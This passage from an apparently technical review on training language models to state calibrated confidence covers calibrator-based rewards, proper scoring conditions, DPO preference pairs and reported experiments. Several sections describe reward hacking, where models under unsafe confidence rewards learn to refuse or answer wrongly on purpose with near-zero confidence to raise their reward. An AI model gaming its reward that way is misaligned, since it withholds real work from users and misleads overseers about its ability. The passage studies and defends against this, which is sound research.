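| A | 0.9 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
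| B | 0.5 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.65 |

This calibrator is perfectly calibrated overall. A quarter of the answers with g = 0.6 are on A and three quarters are on B, so their accuracy is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. The same calculation for the answers with g = 0.8 gives 0.8.

Suppose the model recognises the topic but nothing else that affects g. If the reward uses the squared gap, the model learns the mean of g for each topic, so it states 0.75 on A and 0.65 on B. It is underconfident by 0.15 on A and overconfident by 0.15 on B, which gives an ECE of 0.15. A model that couldn't recognise the topic would state 0.70 everywhere and have an ECE of zero.

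In other respects, the trained model is better than its calibrator, with a Brier score of 0.193 against 0.200 for g and an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.62. Averaging over each topic removes the random variation in g and keeps the real difference between topics, though it understates that difference. So a rise in ECE after training doesn't always mean the model has failed to internalise the signal.

For the model to be calibrated, the mean of g has to equal the accuracy within every group of answers that the model can tell apart, not just overall. Developers can check this on held-out answers by comparing mean g with accuracy for each topic, question format, answer length and level of the model's original stated confidence. The differences can be large in practice, as Pinocchio's poor calibration on unfamiliar domains suggests. Developers can then recalibrate g within any group where the two differ,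 which in the example would move the targets to 0.9 and 0.5.

Nobody can list every group that a language model can recognise, so a more general check would be to fit a probe on the model's activations to predict the calibrator's error, y − g. If the probe predicts this error on new questions, the activations contain information that g misses, and the developers can add the prediction to g before training. This check follows from the requirement above but is only a proposal.

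### How a gap penalty can reward refusals

The discussion so far applies to fixed answers. Online reinforcement learning usually trains the whole response, so the confidence reward can change the answers too. The gap penalty doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, so a wrong answer gets no penalty if the calibrator gives it 0.05 and the model states 0.05.

A wrong answer can earn the highest reward, because the calibrator's score g is very easy to predict for some wrong answers. Suppose the model's real attempts at a question get g = 0.3 half the time and g = 0.9 the other half, and the model can't tell which is which. It does best by stating 0.6, which gives an average squared error of 0.09. If it writes "I don't know" instead, the calibrator returns about 0 every time, so the model can state 0 with almost no error, and training will reinforce the refusal.

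Li and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2.5-7B for one pass through the data on correctness alone, then another on confidence alone. During the second pass, the confidence reward rose while the responses became much shorter. When asked for the x that makes the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) parallel, which is −2, the model replied that it needed more context and stated a confidence of 0.003. On a trigonometry question, it replied that the instruction was unclear and stated a confidence of 0.005.

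This result is especially relevant because the confidence reward was based on the squared gap between stated confidence and a graded target, as in the calibrator method. The main difference is that Li and colleagues calculated the target from the model's current answers, so it fell to zero as the model stopped answering. A frozen calibrator fitted without refusals might give them a score other than zero. But if it gave nearly all of them the same score, the model could match that score just as easily.

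### Conditions for a safe reward

The usual protection is to add a reward for correctness, but the balance between the two parts has to be right. Tan and colleagues worked out the conditions under which a model never gains by answering badly. They consider rewards based on outcomes, with R(c) for a right answer stated with confidence c and W(c) for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability p earns pR(c) + (1 − p)W(c) on average. The reward is safe if and only if it meets three conditions:

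1. The slopes of the two functions satisfy R′(c)/(c − 1) = W′(c)/c at every c. If h(c) is their common value, the slope of the average reward is (c − p)h(c), which is zero at c = p.
2. h(c) is never positive. The average reward then never falls as c rises towards p and never rises beyond it, so p is a best choice. If h(c) is always negative, p is the only best choice.
3. As c approaches 0, R(c) is at least as large as W(c).

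The first two conditions make the reward proper, and adding the third ensures that becoming more accurate never lowers it. If a model states its true probability p of being right, its average reward changes with p at a rate of R(p) − W(p). Under the first two conditions, R never falls and W never rises as c increases. So if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one near c = 0, it does so at every confidence, and the rate is never negative.

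If a reward fails the third condition, a model can score higher by being less accurate. The Brier reward without a correctness term fails it, because a model that honestly states its probability p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average. A model that is right 40% of the time and states 0.4 earns −0.24. If it replaces half its answers with gibberish, it is right 20% of the time and earns −0.16 by stating 0.2. If it answers everything with gibberish and states 0, it earns 0, the highest possible score.

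Adding 1 to the Brier reward for a right answer gives the RLCR reward, which Damani and colleagues proved safe. Its functions are R(c) = 1 − (1 − c)² and W(c) = −c², so h(c) is −2 everywhere. Both functions are 0 at c = 0, so the third condition holds with equality. If the Brier part has a weight k, a right answer at c = 0 gets 1 − k and a wrong one gets 0, so k must not exceed 1.

With k = 2, a model that is right 30% of the time and states 0.3 earns an average reward of −0.12, but it can earn 0 by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0. Giving up this way earns more whenever p, the model's chance of being right, is below 0.5. With k = 1, a model that states p earns p² on average, so trying is always better than giving up, but the difference is small on very hard questions, only 0.0025 at p = 0.05. Lowering k to 0.5 raises it to 0.026, which suggests using a smaller k when the training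 questions are hard.

The logarithmic score has a different problem, which is that it can reward deliberately wrong answers. With a weight k, a right answer earns 1 + k ln c, which falls without limit as c approaches 0, while a wrong answer at c = 0 loses nothing. With k = 1, a model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer at c = 0 than by trying to be right whenever p is below about 0.65. Tan and colleagues avoid this by using a weight of about 0.19 and keeping c between 1/203 and 202/203, so that the third condition holds over the whole permitted range.

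A reward can meet all three conditions without being bounded. Tan and colleagues also test a Brier–log hybrid, with R(c) = c and W(c) = c + ln(1 − c), which meets them even though its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as c approaches 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore gives an incomplete explanation when it attributes the safety of the Brier reward to its being bounded. The ordinary logarithmic score fails specifically because it places an unlimited penalty on right answers with low confidence.

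### Choosing among safe rewards

Many rewards meet the conditions, and they differ in which mistakes they penalize most. Tan and colleagues show this with a quiz in which a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering raises a player's expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Apart from constants, every safe reward is a weighted sum of the scores from such quizzes over all values of t, with the model answering whenever its stated confidence is at least t.

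The Brier reward with k = 1 gives each quiz a weight of 2(1 − t), so low thresholds count most. The Brier–log hybrid weights all quizzes equally, so high thresholds count for more than under the Brier reward, and the hybrid penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. At p = 0.7, stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.13 under the hybrid, and stating 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. Under the Brier reward, both lower it by 0.04. The hybrid may therefore suit a system that acts without human review only when its confidence is very high.

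The experiments broadly agree with this. On BigMath, a set of mathematics problems, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with a series of safe rewards that ran from lenient to strict on overconfidence. With a correctness reward alone, average confidence was 32 percentage points above accuracy. The gap was 18 points with the most lenient reward that included confidence, 2 points with the Brier reward and 1 point with the hybrid. AUROC rose steadily as the rewards became stricter, from 0.67 with the most lenient reward that included confidence to 0.82 with Brier and 0.85 with the hybrid.

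The hybrid did much worse on DeepMath-103K, a harder set. Its accuracy on the easy questions was 33%, compared with 53% for correctness alone and 51% for Brier, and it was also lower on the medium and hard questions. So a reward that is safe in theory can still lead to worse answers. The hybrid may have done worse because it gives little reward for a small improvement on a hard question, about half as much as Brier when p is close to 0.

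### What unsafe rewards did in experiments

The same experiments included rewards that break the third condition. With the Brier score or the logarithmic score alone, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on BigMath fell to 0.01%, compared with 67% when the reward counted only correctness. Its ECE was 0.005, compared with 0.024 for the safe Brier reward, so choosing a model by calibration alone would have favored the one that got almost every question wrong. The 0.005 came mostly from converting scores from 0 to 100 into probabilities, which turns a stated 0 into 0.005.

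When the correctness reward was present but too weak, training sometimes hurt accuracy more on some questions than on others. For one test, Tan and colleagues removed two of the ten source passages that accompany each HotpotQA question. Easy questions kept both relevant passages, medium ones lost one and hard ones lost both. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy after training with four of the rewards.

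| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus Brier, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithm, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier weight reduced the number of correct answers by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones. The theory predicts this, since giving up is most attractive where p is low. The logarithmic reward caused a larger drop at every difficulty level, as one would expect from its higher threshold of 0.65. By the end of training with unsafe rewards, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

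The theory is less reliable at predicting when a model will learn to earn more reward by giving up on questions. On DeepMath-103K, both unsafe combinations reduced accuracy to nearly zero, even on easy questions. On BigMath, the double-weight Brier reward did no visible harm. Accuracy on the hard questions was 31.9%, compared with 32.3% when only correctness was rewarded, although the model could have earned more by giving up on many of them. A short trial without a drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe. With the safe logarithmic version, accuracy stayed close to the correctness-only level on all four datasets.

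### Using the calibrator in a safe reward

To protect the answers from the confidence reward, Li and colleagues apply the squared gap only to the tokens that state the confidence, and the correctness reward only to the answer tokens. They compared this with applying both rewards to the whole response, training on mathematics in each case. On mathematics, the whole-response version did slightly better, with accuracy of 52.8% against 49.9% and an ECE of 0.09 against 0.12. On code, which neither version was trained on, accuracy was about the same, but the separated version had an AUROC of 0.74, against 0.52.

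Even with separate rewards, training the confidence can still affect the answers, because the same weights produce both. Developers therefore still have to measure accuracy during training, even if they fix the answers in advance and train only the confidence.

If both rewards apply to the whole response, the obvious way to combine them is y − k(c − g)². If the mean of g equals the accuracy p for every kind of answer the model can recognise, an attempt earns at most p − kv on average, where v is the variance in g that the model can't predict. Since g is between 0 and 1 and has mean p, v is at most p(1 − p). So if k is at most 1, an attempt can earn at least p² on average, and refusing, which earns 0, is never better.

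But this reward can favour the worse of two real answers. Suppose one way of answering is right 60% of the time, and the calibrator gives it 0.9 on two thirds of the questions and 0 on the rest. The variance of its score is 0.18, so with k = 1 it earns 0.42. Another way is right 50% of the time but always gets g = 0.5, so its score has no variance and it earns 0.50. The model would learn to give the less accurate answer because its score is easier to predict.

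Adding g(1 − g) to the simple gap penalty fixes this. The full reward is then y − g(1 − c)² − (1 − g)c², and under the same assumption about g its average is p² − (c − p)². This equals the average of the RLCR reward, so the same guarantee applies. In the example, the more accurate way of answering now earns 0.36 and the other earns 0.25. Using g instead of the outcome y also makes the confidence part of the reward less noisy.

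This result comes from algebra rather than an experiment, and it depends on g being unbiased. If g is biased, the full reward favours answers with g close to 0 or 1, even if the calibrator is wrong about them. The correctness term also requires a known outcome. For ungraded questions, the developers could use g in place of the outcome, but the model would then be rewarded for inflating g.

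## Turning the reward into preference pairs for DPO

Before training starts, the model answers a set of questions, the calibrator scores the answers, and a script uses the scores to build pairs of preferred and rejected responses. DPO then trains on these pairs without sampling new answers or running the calibrator again, so it uses less compute than online reinforcement learning. However, a choice between two responses carries less information than a reward, and how much of that information the developers preserve depends on how they build the pairs.

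### From the reward to the DPO loss

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. For a question x and a response a, the objective is

E[r(x, a)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and the average is over responses from π. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)), which grows as the model favours responses that the reference model rarely gives. The constant β sets the price of drifting.

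The model that maximises this objective has a simple form:

π*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of π*, the objective is β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective.

Suppose the calibrator gives an answer a score of g = 0.6, and the reward for stating confidence c is the negative squared gap, −(c − 0.6)². The reference model states one of six confidence values, usually 0.9 or 1.0.

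| Stated confidence | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 2% | 5% | 12% | 50% | 30% |
| Reward | −0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.16 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 2.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% | 19.2% | 48.6% | 14.5% |
| Optimum at β = 0.01 | 8.3% | 45.1% | 41.5% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

At β = 0.1, the best model still outputs 0.9 about 49% of the time, and its average confidence falls only from 0.90 to 0.85. At β = 0.01, about 87% of the probability is on 0.6 and 0.7, and the average is 0.64. The most likely value remains 0.9 until β falls below about 0.035. Only the ratio r/β matters, so multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Squared gaps are small, so a β that works for other rewards can leave stated confidence almost unchanged.

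The reference model also limits the result. If it gave 0.6 a probability of one in a million instead of 2%, the best model at β = 0.01 would still be about 60 times as likely to state 0.9 as 0.6. Models that rarely state moderate confidence may therefore need some supervised training on varied confidence values before DPO.

DPO aims at the same optimum but doesn't compute rewards during training. Rearranging the formula for π* gives r(x, a) = β log(π*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β log Z(x), so a model's probabilities imply a reward for every response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, a judge prefers response w to response l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)). Z(x) is the same for both responses and cancels. The loss for one pair is

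−log σ(u), where u = β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l))

The quantity u is the reward difference that the current model implies. It starts at 0 because the model and the reference model are identical at first, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69.

### Building the pairs

The natural preference pair for this method is two responses that give the same answer with different confidences. For example, both responses to the river question give 412 km, but one states a confidence of 0.6 and the other 0.9. With g = 0.6, the script marks the response that states 0.6 as preferred.

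If the confidence comes after the answer, the answer's probability is the same in both responses and cancels out of u, so the loss depends only on the probabilities of the two confidence values. This also removes the incentive to refuse that a gap penalty creates in online training, since no pair rewards one answer over another. If the model states its confidence first, the answer follows a different number in each response, so its probability no longer cancels.

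The developers still have to choose the rejected value, and there are three obvious sources for it.

The simplest choice for the rejected confidence is a random wrong value. Over many pairs, random draws cover the whole scale, so the model learns something about every number. But most draws are values that the model would hardly ever state, and making them even rarer does little. On a scale from 0 to 10, if the model's usual value is wrong, a random draw from the ten wrong values will pick it only one time in ten.

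Taking the rejected value from the model's own output means that DPO penalizes the confidence values the model actually gets wrong. But the pairs may all push confidence in the same direction. If the model nearly always states 0.9 and the calibrator usually returns less, 0.9 is nearly always the rejected value. The model can then lower its loss by avoiding 0.9 everywhere, without learning which answers are doubtful.

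A rejected value close to g trains the model to make finer distinctions, but errors in the calibrator can easily reverse the label. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and the calibrator's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A comparison of 0.6 with 0.9 is mislabeled only if g exceeds 0.75, which happens about 7% of the time. If the comparison is with 0.7 instead, the threshold drops to 0.65, which g exceeds about 31% of the time.

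A sensible compromise would be to include the model's own value in most pairs, add random values for coverage, and skip pairs where the two values are about equally far from g. The set should also include pairs where the model's own value is preferred, since they counter the push away from high numbers. No published experiment compares these choices directly.

### What hard labels lose

With the squared gap and g = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.09 more reward than stating 0.9. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge with this reward would prefer 0.6 only 52% of the time, because σ(0.09) ≈ 0.52. The usual DPO dataset always labels 0.6 as preferred, both in this pair and against 0.7, where the reward difference is only 0.01.

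Hard labels also remove the optimum from the worked example. If the label is always the same, the loss −log σ(u) keeps falling as u grows, so no finite value of u is best. At β = 0.1, the true optimum raises the ratio of the probability of 0.6 to that of 0.9 to about 2.5 times its value in the reference model. Training on hard labels pushes the ratio well past that. Even when the model is a thousand times as likely to state 0.6 as 0.9, the loss is still 0.31 and training keeps increasing the ratio. In practice, where the model stops depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and β loses its exact meaning.

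Soft labels fix this. The developers know the reward, so they can calculate the preference probability q = σ(r(w) − r(l)) and use the loss −q log σ(u) − (1 − q) log σ(−u), which is minimised at u = r(w) − r(l), or 0.09 in the example. They can also regress directly on the reward difference by minimising (u − (r(w) − r(l)))², which gives the same u for a single pair. If the pairs link all the confidence values, minimising either loss recovers the distribution in the table.

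A variant called IPO also uses a squared loss, which prevents u from growing without limit, but its target is the same for every pair, whatever the size of the gap. The target for the difference in log-ratios, u/β, is 1/(2β). At β = 0.1 this is 5, which means multiplying the odds of the preferred value over the rejected one by about 148, whether the values are 0.6 and 0.9 or 0.6 and 0.7.

Hard labels cause a less obvious problem when the model can't tell answers apart. Suppose the calibrator scores 40% of such answers at 0.9, 30% at 0.6 and 30% at 0.5. Penalizing the squared gap should train the model to state the mean, 0.69. The confidence it learns to state depends on which pairs and loss are used, as the table shows for a model that states confidence in steps of 0.1.

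| Pairs and loss | What the model learns | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| g against a random value, hard label | The most common value of g | 0.9 |
| Two values, the nearer to g preferred, hard label | Roughly the median of g | 0.6 |
| Two values, soft label from the squared gap | Very nearly the mean of g | 0.7 |
| Two values, regression on the reward difference | The mean of g | 0.7 |

In the first row, 0.9 wins because it is preferred more often than any other value. In the second, 0.6 wins because each comparison depends only on which side of the midpoint between the two values g falls. Against 0.9, the midpoint is 0.75, and g is below that for 60% of the answers. So a developer who chooses the squared gap and then builds ordinary DPO pairs loses the property that made the squared gap attractive. These results follow from the algebra of the losses. The experiments in the rest of this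 section all use hard labels or IPO.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO's loss can also fall while the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely, because it depends only on how the preferred response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Supervised training doesn't have this problem.

Suppose 0.6 is the preferred confidence and 0.9 the rejected one, and training reduces the model's probability of stating 0.6 from 2% to 1% and of stating 0.9 from 50% to 1%. Nearly all the rest moves to 1.0, so the model is more overconfident. But the loss for this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.55 at β = 0.1, because the probability of stating 0.6 relative to 0.9 has risen 25-fold.

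This can happen because the two responses are nearly identical. The same weights produce both numbers, so an update that makes one number less likely can also make similar numbers less likely. If other pairs compare 1.0 with 0.6, they will correct this particular shift, which is a good reason to vary the rejected values. But the pairs can't cover everything the model might write in place of a number. The answer's probability can also drift, because it cancels out of the loss.

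Soft labels don't remove the problem, because the loss still depends only on relative changes in probability. Developers can add a supervised term, −λ log π(w), which rewards a high probability for the preferred response. At a minimum, they should track that probability during training instead of relying on the loss. In online reinforcement learning, a model that moved probability to a stated confidence of 1.0 would soon sample that response and receive a low reward for it.

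### LoVeC: confidence for every sentence

The fullest test of DPO with an outside judge used long answers. In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to write a paragraph about a person, place or thing and put a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. GPT-4o checked each sentence against search results or Wikipedia pages and rated its accuracy from 0 to 10. On 312 sentences, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average rating from two human annotators, close to the 0.91 between the annotators.

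For each pair, the untrained model writes a paragraph, and the fact-checker rates each sentence. The preferred response is that paragraph with the ratings inserted as confidence scores. The rejected response has the same sentences, but each score is a random whole number from 0 to 10 other than the correct rating. The rating serves as g, though it measures how much of a sentence is right and isn't strictly a probability.

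The original models often failed to produce scores in the required format, so Zhang and colleagues began with one pass of supervised training on the preferred responses. The resulting model became the reference model for DPO. They then trained each model for a second pass with more supervised training, DPO or GRPO, which is an online method. The GRPO reward was logarithmic. It came from a fact-checker based on a frozen copy of the model itself, because calling GPT-4o throughout training would have cost too much.

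In one test, the models scored fixed paragraphs, so all methods were compared on the same sentences. The table gives the results for Llama on the test portion of WildHallucinations, the dataset that also supplied the training questions. It uses a version of ECE for graded labels, and the rank correlation compares stated confidence with GPT-4o's ratings.

| Method | Fact-checker in training | Brier score | ECE | Rank correlation |
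|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | None | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 |
| Supervised | GPT-4o | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.51 |
| DPO | GPT-4o | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.60 |
| DPO | Llama-3-8B | 0.072 | 0.098 | 0.58 |
| GRPO | Llama-3-8B | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.57 |

DPO clearly beat supervised training on the same preferred responses. It also beat LUQ, which compares several sampled paragraphs and had a Brier score of 0.145. DPO kept its advantage over supervised training on two datasets that the models had not trained on. The Brier score for biographies was 0.090 with DPO and 0.166 with supervised training, and for a broader set of Wikipedia subjects, 0.096 with DPO and 0.180 with supervised training.

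DPO and GRPO are harder to compare because they didn't always use the same fact-checker. When both used Llama's ratings, GRPO had a better Brier score (0.057) than DPO (0.072). The gap was smaller when the models wrote their own paragraphs, with 0.060 for GRPO and 0.071 for DPO. For Gemma, DPO with GPT-4o's ratings (0.041) beat GRPO with Gemma's own ratings (0.073), but no test gave both methods the same ratings, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from better ratings. The Llama result suggests that a weak fact-checker with access to evidence is still useful.

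The supervised model's ECE was probably high because Zhang and colleagues always took the model's most likely score. Supervised training teaches a model how often each score occurs, but taking only the most likely score discards that information. If 10 is the most common score for a certain kind of sentence, the model writes 10 even when many such sentences contain errors. By the argument in the earlier table, DPO with random rejected scores should favour the most common score even more strongly, so the theory doesn't explain why ECE fell. DPO may have helped the model recognise more of the doubtful sentences, as the rise in rank correlation suggests, and one pass through the data probably left it far from the theoretical optimum.

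Two further experiments changed the loss. Replacing the logarithmic reward in GRPO with the squared gap raised the Brier score from 0.057 to 0.070, and the absolute gap raised it to 0.085, as one would expect from a penalty that trains the model toward the median. The advantage of the logarithmic reward over the squared gap is harder to interpret, because the implementation also rescaled the reward and raised it to the power of 1.5. This makes the reward slightly improper, so a model that is right 70% of the time does best by stating about 0.72, though a scale of whole numbers would usually hide the difference. The other experiment used a regression loss on the scores in supervised training, which worsened the Brier score to 0.129.

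DPO training did little visible damage to Llama's paragraphs. Their average length stayed at about 134 words, and their factual accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.72 before training. The ability to state calibrated confidence also transferred partly to short answers. On TriviaQA, the DPO model had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.07, compared with 0.50 and 0.69 for the untrained model's stated confidence. A model trained online on 174,000 TriviaQA examples had a much higher AUROC, 0.86.

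Zhang and colleagues also examined which tokens the models ranked as most likely where a score should appear. For a correct sentence about King's College, Cambridge, all three trained versions of Llama put 10 first. After GRPO, the other scores followed in order from 9 down to 0. After DPO, the order began 10, 9, 8, 7, 11, and fragments such as "tenth" appeared among the valid scores further down. After supervised training, the second most likely score was 0. For an incorrect sentence, however, DPO was nearly as orderly as GRPO, with both putting 2 first, followed by scores increasingly far from it.

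The way the pairs are built may explain the disorder, though two sentences can't establish a general pattern. When the correct score is 10, the rejected score is as likely to be 9 as 0, so no pair teaches the model that 9 is the smaller error. Invalid tokens also never appear in a rejected response, whereas in online training the model sometimes writes them and is penalized. Pairs of two valid scores, with the one nearer the correct score preferred, would at least teach the model the order of the scale.

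### When the target is the model's own probability

*Direct Confidence Alignment* uses pairs of almost the same form, but its target comes from inside the model. For each multiple-choice question, the model gives an answer letter and a confidence percentage. The rejected response is the original, and the preferred response replaces the percentage with the probability that the model assigned to the letter. *Direct Confidence Alignment* trains three models with IPO loss on 9,348 such pairs, drawn from MMLU and a reading-comprehension test.

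The table shows the average absolute gap (in percentage points) and the rank correlation between the two kinds of confidence, both averaged over four datasets.

| Model | Gap before | Gap after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.9 | 5.0 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.0 | 48.9 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 44.0 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Gemma's improvement may be less impressive than it looks. Before training, its stated confidence and token probabilities were both mostly between 90% and 100%, and the authors suspect that training partly reinforced its habit of stating high confidence. A model that always did so would have a small average gap between the two. The rise in correlation suggests that Gemma learned something more, but 0.42 is still modest.

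Mistral and Llama became underconfident relative to their token probabilities. Mistral stated a confidence between 40% and 50% on most questions, and Llama's stated confidence shifted to between 0% and 50%. For Llama, part of the problem may be that the token probabilities used as the target changed during training. They were mostly between 25% and 50% before training and rose to between 50% and 100%, while its stated confidence ended up close to the old values. Mistral's token probabilities also rose. A frozen external calibrator wouldn't shift in this way, although its scores could still become outdated if the model's answers changed.

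Another possible explanation for Mistral's results is that the likelihood of the preferred responses fell during training. If the rejected percentages were mostly high, training could have made high numbers less likely in general and made numbers that neither response contained more likely. *Direct Confidence Alignment* doesn't report the likelihood of the preferred responses, so this is a guess.

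Training also changed the models' answers, even though both responses in each pair gave the same answer. Llama's accuracy on MMLU rose from 39.9% to 49.8%, while Mistral's fell from 55.9% to 48.9%. Mistral's accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell, from 32.8% to 21.0%.

### Pairs based on how confident an answer sounds

A user may judge an answer's confidence by its tone and detail as well as by any confidence score it states. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) built preference pairs that took all of these cues into account. A Mistral-7B model, the speaker, gave ten answers to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. Another copy, the listener, read each response with the answer blanked out and estimated whether to accept it. This forced the listener to rely on how the response sounded, since it might otherwise have used its own knowledge.

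The preferences followed a fixed ranking:

1. A right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that it rejects tie for best.
2. A right answer that the listener rejects comes next.
3. A wrong answer that the listener accepts is worst.

The listener accepted a response if its probability was above 0.66, the median for the training data. The two responses in a pair could differ in both wording and answer, unlike in the pairs for stated numbers. This produced about 14,000 pairs.

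DPO on these pairs raised the AUROC of the listener's probabilities from 0.54 to 0.74 for Mistral-7B and from 0.53 to 0.80 for Llama3-70B. ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.12 for Mistral and from 0.27 to 0.14 for Llama. Both metrics measure the listener's confidence, not a number that the speaker states. Some of the change also came from refusals to answer, which ECE doesn't count. Mistral declined to answer 25% of questions after training, compared with 1% before, although the training data contained no such refusals.

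The effect also appeared in a small test with five human annotators. Excluding questions whose answers they already knew, the annotators accepted 32 wrong answers out of 79 responses from the original Mistral and 17 out of 78 from the trained one. They accepted almost the same number of right answers, 31 from the original and 30 from the trained model. This result matters most for users, although the confident answers could be abrasive. One response gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its rationale for the month of the attack.

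The listener's threshold discards graded information, as a hard label does. A calibrator-based version could instead prefer the response for which the listener's probability is closer to g. This would account for tone and use a graded target, but nobody appears to have tested it.

Leng and colleagues use a simpler method for stated confidence, calibrated DPO, which adds two comparisons to the ordinary preference between a good and a bad response. It trains the model to prefer a high confidence score (7 to 10) over a low one (0 to 3) for the good response, and a low score over a high one for the bad response. Existing preference data determines which response is good, so the method needs no new correctness labels.

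The experiment started with a Mistral-7B model already trained with DPO and compared the calibrated version of DPO with further ordinary DPO on the same responses. The results below are for answers with step-by-step reasoning.

| Dataset | ECE: original | ECE: ordinary DPO | ECE: calibrated DPO | AUROC: ordinary DPO | AUROC: calibrated DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.418 | 0.346 | 0.189 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
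| TruthfulQA | 0.325 | 0.217 | 0.176 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.185 | 0.092 | 0.068 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.055 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Calibrated DPO had the lowest ECE on every dataset in the full comparison except SciQ, one of six, although the paper claims consistently lower ECE. When the model answered SciQ questions without reasoning first, ECE was 0.097 after calibrated DPO, compared with 0.015 after ordinary DPO and 0.085 before either kind of training. Ranking still improved, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.52 for ordinary DPO.

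The pairs contain no intermediate target, which may explain the uneven results. If a type of response is good 60% of the time, the high score wins 60% of the comparisons. With β = 0.1, the odds of a high score rise by a factor of about 58 at the optimum for that comparison. Training therefore teaches the model to choose between high and low scores, but not to state 0.6.

### Pairs about correctness alone

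The evidence that ordinary correctness pairs harm calibration is mixed. The DPO experiment in *Know When You're Wrong* measured confidence from token probabilities, not from a number that the model writes. Averaged over seven tasks, ranking became slightly worse, with AUROC falling from 0.806 to 0.785, but ECE improved from 0.163 to 0.117. The paper attributes the improvement to higher accuracy, which would by itself narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, because on TriviaQA ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.172 even though accuracy dropped by about one percentage point.

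In the preference pairs for multiple-choice questions, the rejected response was a random wrong option. For mathematics and trivia, it was an empty string, which teaches the model to answer but not to judge its answers. On GSM8K, AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. Another group of pairs did concern confidence. The model was shown one of its own answers and asked whether it was correct. The preferred response was the right verdict, "Yes" or "No", and the rejected response was the wrong one.

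With hard labels, as in those verdict pairs, the optimum changes the log-odds of "Yes" by log(p/(1 − p))/β, where p is the probability that a certain kind of answer is right. With the paper's β of 0.05, this multiplies the odds by about 3,300 for a kind of answer that is right 60% of the time and divides them by the same amount for one that is right 40% of the time. Confidence should therefore jump from near 0 to near 1 at about p = 0.5.

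The TriviaQA results are similar. After DPO, the model's average confidence was 0.00 for a group of answers with 27% accuracy, 0.29 for one with 42% and 1.00 for one with 62%. Before training, confidence had already reached 0.98 for a group with 34% accuracy. DPO moved the jump from low to high confidence closer to 50% accuracy, which lowered ECE, but the model still expressed almost no intermediate confidence. GRPO with yes-or-no rewards produced a similar jump, so the problem isn't unique to DPO. Supervised training on the correct verdicts gave an ECE of 0.050 and an AUROC of 0.908 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.172 and 0.851 after DPO. Supervised training minimises the cross-entropy on the verdict, which is lowest when the model's confidence equals p.

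Other experiments with ordinary pairs gave mixed results. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained on pairs chosen only by correctness. The listener's AUROC rose for all three base models, though by much less than with the full method. For the chat versions, it fell for Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B and rose for Llama3-8B. When Leng and colleagues continued training with ordinary DPO, ECE fell on all six datasets, with and without reasoning. They had selected pairs whose two responses differed greatly in quality, which may have helped.

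## Training online and scoring against outcomes instead

Online reinforcement learning uses the reward directly instead of turning it into preference pairs. The model responds to a question several times, the calibrator scores each response, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. If the answers can be graded, the same training works without a calibrator, because the reward can compare the stated confidence with whether the answer was correct. So far, the published evidence is stronger for scoring against outcomes.

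### One GRPO step on one question

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several responses to the same question. Suppose the model answers the river question four times, and the correct length is 412 km. The reward is the calibrator-based one derived earlier, y − g(1 − c)² − (1 − g)c².

| Response | Answer | c | g | y | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 km | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
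| 2 | 412 km | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.76 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 380 km | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.65 | −1.30 |
| 4 | 380 km | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.64 |

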